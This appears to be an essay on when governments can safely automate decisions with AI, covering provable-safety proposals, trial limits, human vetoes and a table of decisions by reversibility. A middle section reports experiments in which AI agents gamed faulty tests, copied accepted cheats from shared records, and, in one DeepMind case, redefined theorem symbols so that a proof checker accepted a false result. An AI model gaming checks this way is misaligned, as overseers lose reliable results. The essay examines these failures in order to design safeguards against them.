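If an AI system has a one in a thousand chance of error each day, its chance of running without an error is 99 per cent over ten days but only 69 per cent over a year. The paper therefore suggests approving an AI system for a limited time, watching for signs that the model is wrong, and keeping a simpler backup controller ready.

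Andrew Dickson objects that a proof applies to symbols, and that nobody can represent biology or society in symbols precisely enough. When a rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers had proved that its software was free of certain internal faults, but had proved nothing about the landing. One of the paper's examples is an AI that designs DNA and must show that the risk from each sequence is acceptably low. Dickson answers that to predict exactly what a new virus would do, biologists would have to measure the starting state of a body of 36 trillion cells and simulate the virus inside it for years. He compares this with a simulation that covered 20 minutes of a minimal bacterium's life. Biologists have since simulated the bacterium's whole life cycle, but they are still far from being able to simulate a human body.

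He also points out that a proof about a machine is useful only to someone who knows they are dealing with that machine. A citizen who uses a government's AI over the internet has no way to check this.

One reader replied that Dickson had attacked a stronger claim than the paper needs. The paper's more modest examples include a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such a machine could check every order against a list of forbidden sequences without simulating patients, although it would miss any dangerous sequence not on the list. Steve Omohundro, one of the paper's co-authors, replied that engineers can design new systems to be easy to verify, so they don't have to verify existing ones. A small trusted program can then check a proof supplied by an untrusted AI.

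Another reader likes software that carries its own proofs but sided with Dickson. A programmer can prove that a program does what its owner wants, but to prove that it harms nothing else, they would have to describe every other system it might disrupt, including any undiscovered faults in those systems.

For governments, this distinction matters more than the argument about physics that followed. A finance ministry could prove that its software never spends more than parliament has authorised, because the proof would need only the ministry's accounts. A useful proof that a budget will avoid a recession would require a trustworthy model of recessions.

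With conservative bounds, the method can also be used when biologists don't know the growth rate or the survey error exactly. Suppose they are sure that the fish in the bay have a growth rate of at least 0.2, and that surveys give at most 1.7 times the true stock. By the earlier inequality, a verifier can then approve any catch below 0.2/1.7, or about 12 per cent, of the estimated stock. But Canada's scientists might have been sure of a tighter bound in 1985 and been wrong, and no proof would have revealed the mistake.

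Dalrymple and his co-authors have a general answer to the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. They add that an AI could only be very dangerous if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean that accurate models are possible. The theorem about general agents supports this, but the agent's model might be encoded in billions of numbers that no auditor can interpret.

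Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on the idea since 2024 but has changed its plans. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved so quickly that building specialised ones was no longer worthwhile. Nora Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, that ARIA moved £18 million from specialised models to tools for modelling and proof, and now wants those tools to be more ambitious and ready sooner. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on compulsory checkers "less likely" than before.

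The programme, which ends in late 2027, is starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple said one reason is that results come back much faster in information technology. Energy and transport may follow. For models of climate, epidemics and whole economies, Ammann expects that researchers may have to verify consistency instead of correctness. That is a sensible aim, but a model can be consistent and still be wrong.

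### Limits on what a computer can reach

A government can also let a computer act on a poor model but limit the damage it can do. The simplest way is to try the system in one place first. This assumes that the place resembles the others, that the effects stay inside it, and that they appear before the trial ends.

The second assumption can fail when a computer sets taxes. Suppose it cuts business taxes in one region, which then gains 1,000 jobs. If 800 of those jobs moved from neighbouring regions, the same cut across the country will add only about 200 jobs per region, because every region's neighbours will have made the same cut. Forrester's model of a city also left out effects on neighbouring areas. A trial would have misled the Prussian foresters about later crops, since their first crop of spruce grew very well.

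Governments can also restrict computers to reversible decisions, such as imposing a watering ban that a city can lift the same evening, and leave decisions such as demolishing a neighbourhood to people. The computer itself can be hard to switch off safely. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that disabling a self-driving car's controller on the road would be dangerous, so the car needs a second system that can bring it to a stop. The equivalent for a water department is a written manual procedure and staff who practise it.

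A human veto depends on the overseer having time to look, understanding the proposal and expecting to find mistakes. That expectation tends to fade as the system improves. If an official sees 300 proposals a day and one in 3,000 is faulty, a faulty one appears about once every ten working days, and an official who approved everything unread would be right 99.97 per cent of the time.

The department can measure this problem by adding faulty proposals to the queue on purpose. If it adds 20 a month and the official catches eight, about 60 per cent of similar real faults are probably getting through. Managers could then cut the number of proposals or stop describing the arrangement as human control. The official also needs more options than stopping everything or allowing everything, because by Ashby's law of requisite variety, someone with only those two responses will handle many kinds of fault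 badly.

In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind discuss a further limit, which applies to AI agents that buy and sell on people's behalf. They call a market for these agents a "sandbox economy" and ask how permeable it should be, meaning how easily money and shocks can pass between it and the human economy. They expect such a market to arise by itself and be highly permeable unless somebody designs it deliberately.

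Suppose a city lets agents trade delivery slots for tokens, and caps the total that can be exchanged for money at 10,000 euros a day. If an error in the market takes three days to notice, people can lose at most about 30,000 euros in exchanged tokens. This limit is attractive because it holds even if nobody can model the market or understand how the agents behave. However, the slots belong to real lorries, so a chaotic market could still leave a hospital without supplies. Cutting the market off from the outside completely would prevent this harm, but the market would then be useful only to researchers.

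### Cheating that spreads between agents

A cap on money does not stop agents from copying one another's methods. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents, on how far cheating can spread this way. Each agent had to write a program that passed some tests, but one test contained a wrong answer, so correct programs failed it. The instructions told agents not to use tricks to pass the tests and to report any task they could not complete.

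Only 7 per cent of the agents that worked alone cheated. Among agents that could read a shared record of their teammates' work, 94 per cent cheated when they saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent when the record contained only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated, having learned a method that worked.

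Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256, where each saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. The share of agents that cheated on the first problem rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three further rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, the share stayed at 12 per cent.

A trial in one office could easily miss cheating that spreads between agents. Suppose an agent working alone cheats once in 1,000 tasks. If ten agents do one task each, the chance that at least one cheats is about 1 per cent. With 1,000 agents, it is 63 per cent. If an automatic check then accepts the result and adds it to a shared record, other agents can copy it. The trial would have correctly measured how honest each agent is when working alone, but not what happens when agents learn from one another.

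The experiments don't show that this will happen in a tax office. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. On a second problem in the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Models also differ a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time it saw an accepted cheat, although another team had found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats much more often than an OpenAI model did. A government could reduce the risk by choosing its model carefully, but it would have to test the model on actual government work.

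The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes Google DeepMind agents that were trying to prove mathematical statements, with a proof checker to confirm the results. One agent discovered by itself that it could cheat by changing the meaning of the symbols in a theorem, which made an unproved conjecture trivially true. The checker accepted the proof, the platform automatically added it to a shared library, and other agents found it there while looking for good techniques.

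This is also a warning for anyone who relies on a verifier, because the checker's logic was correct but the statement it checked no longer meant what people thought it meant. ARIA is probably right that trusted proof checkers will be much harder to cheat than ordinary tests, but somebody still has to stop the agents from tampering with the definitions.

Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes tests that agents cannot see, and issuing warnings before acceptance. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents still cheated if the cheat was recorded without a verdict, but 82 per cent did if it was recorded as accepted. A government expanding a trial could also plant a cheat in a larger group of agents, kept apart from real cases, and measure how far it spreads. It should be careful about letting different cities' systems read each other's records. A hundred separate programs are less likely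 to repeat one mistake, but that protection weakens if they all learn from the same records.

### Which decisions pass

None of these methods suits every global decision. Two questions about time do most of the sorting. The first is how long it takes to notice a mistake and correct it, and the second is how long it takes for the harm to become permanent. Automation is reasonable only if

time to notice + time to correct < time until the harm is permanent

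Finding and correcting a mistake in a watering ban takes about two days, and the reservoir may last more than a week. In the bay with a fixed quota, the fish lasted 11 years, so a yearly survey and a year to change the rule would be fast enough if the survey were accurate. But Canada's scientists took about 12 years to discover how badly they had overestimated the cod. Finding and correcting a mistake in a land-use plan may take 20 years or more, while builders can cover a wetland in a summer.

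Correcting mistakes quickly is not enough if people disagree about what counts as a mistake, as they might over a bus timetable that helps most passengers at one suburb's expense. An elected council has to choose the goal first, and residents need somewhere to complain if they think the computer is optimizing for a different one.

| Decision | Results appear in | Can the government undo it? | Agreement on the goal | Highest suitable degree of automation |
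|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing electricity supply | Seconds | Yes | Very high | Computer acts alone |
| Timing traffic lights | Days | Yes | High, except about whose delays count most | Computer acts alone within limits set by the council |
| Banning garden watering | A day | Yes, apart from dead plants | Fairly high | Action subject to veto |
| Setting a duck season | A year | Usually | Fairly high | Official approves each proposal |
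| Setting a fishing quota | A year or more | Not after a collapse | Mixed | Computer may lower the quota, but a person must approve a rise |
| Introducing a new tax | Years | Partly | Low | Decision support |
| Adopting a land-use plan | Decades | Hardly | Low | Decision support |

These placements are judgments, and some are debatable. The fishing quota is the hardest to place. Its feedback is poor and a collapse may be permanent, which counts against automation, but Canada's ministers set the 1989 quota at nearly twice what their scientists advised, which counts against leaving the decision to ministers. The table therefore treats lowering the quota differently from raising it, because most of the fish will still be there next year if the computer sets the quota too low, but may not be if it sets the quota too high. This arrangement favours the fish over fishermen with loans, who could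 go bankrupt in a single bad year, so a parliament should adopt it openly and decide who compensates them.

Some decisions that look like a single item have parts that should be automated to different degrees. In taxation, a computer can check returns for arithmetic errors by itself, because a taxpayer can dispute the result within weeks, but the rule that selects companies for audit should be decided publicly. A target like the United Arab Emirates' goal of automating half of government services in two years doesn't distinguish between these kinds of tasks.

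A decision can also move to another row. If drivers start to follow the traffic computer's forecasts, light timings that worked last year may begin to cause jams. A council could give the computer permission for 12 months at a time and decide in advance how large an error would return control to the engineers. If the permission lapsed unless the council voted to renew it, the city would have a reason to keep paying engineers who can run the lights themselves.
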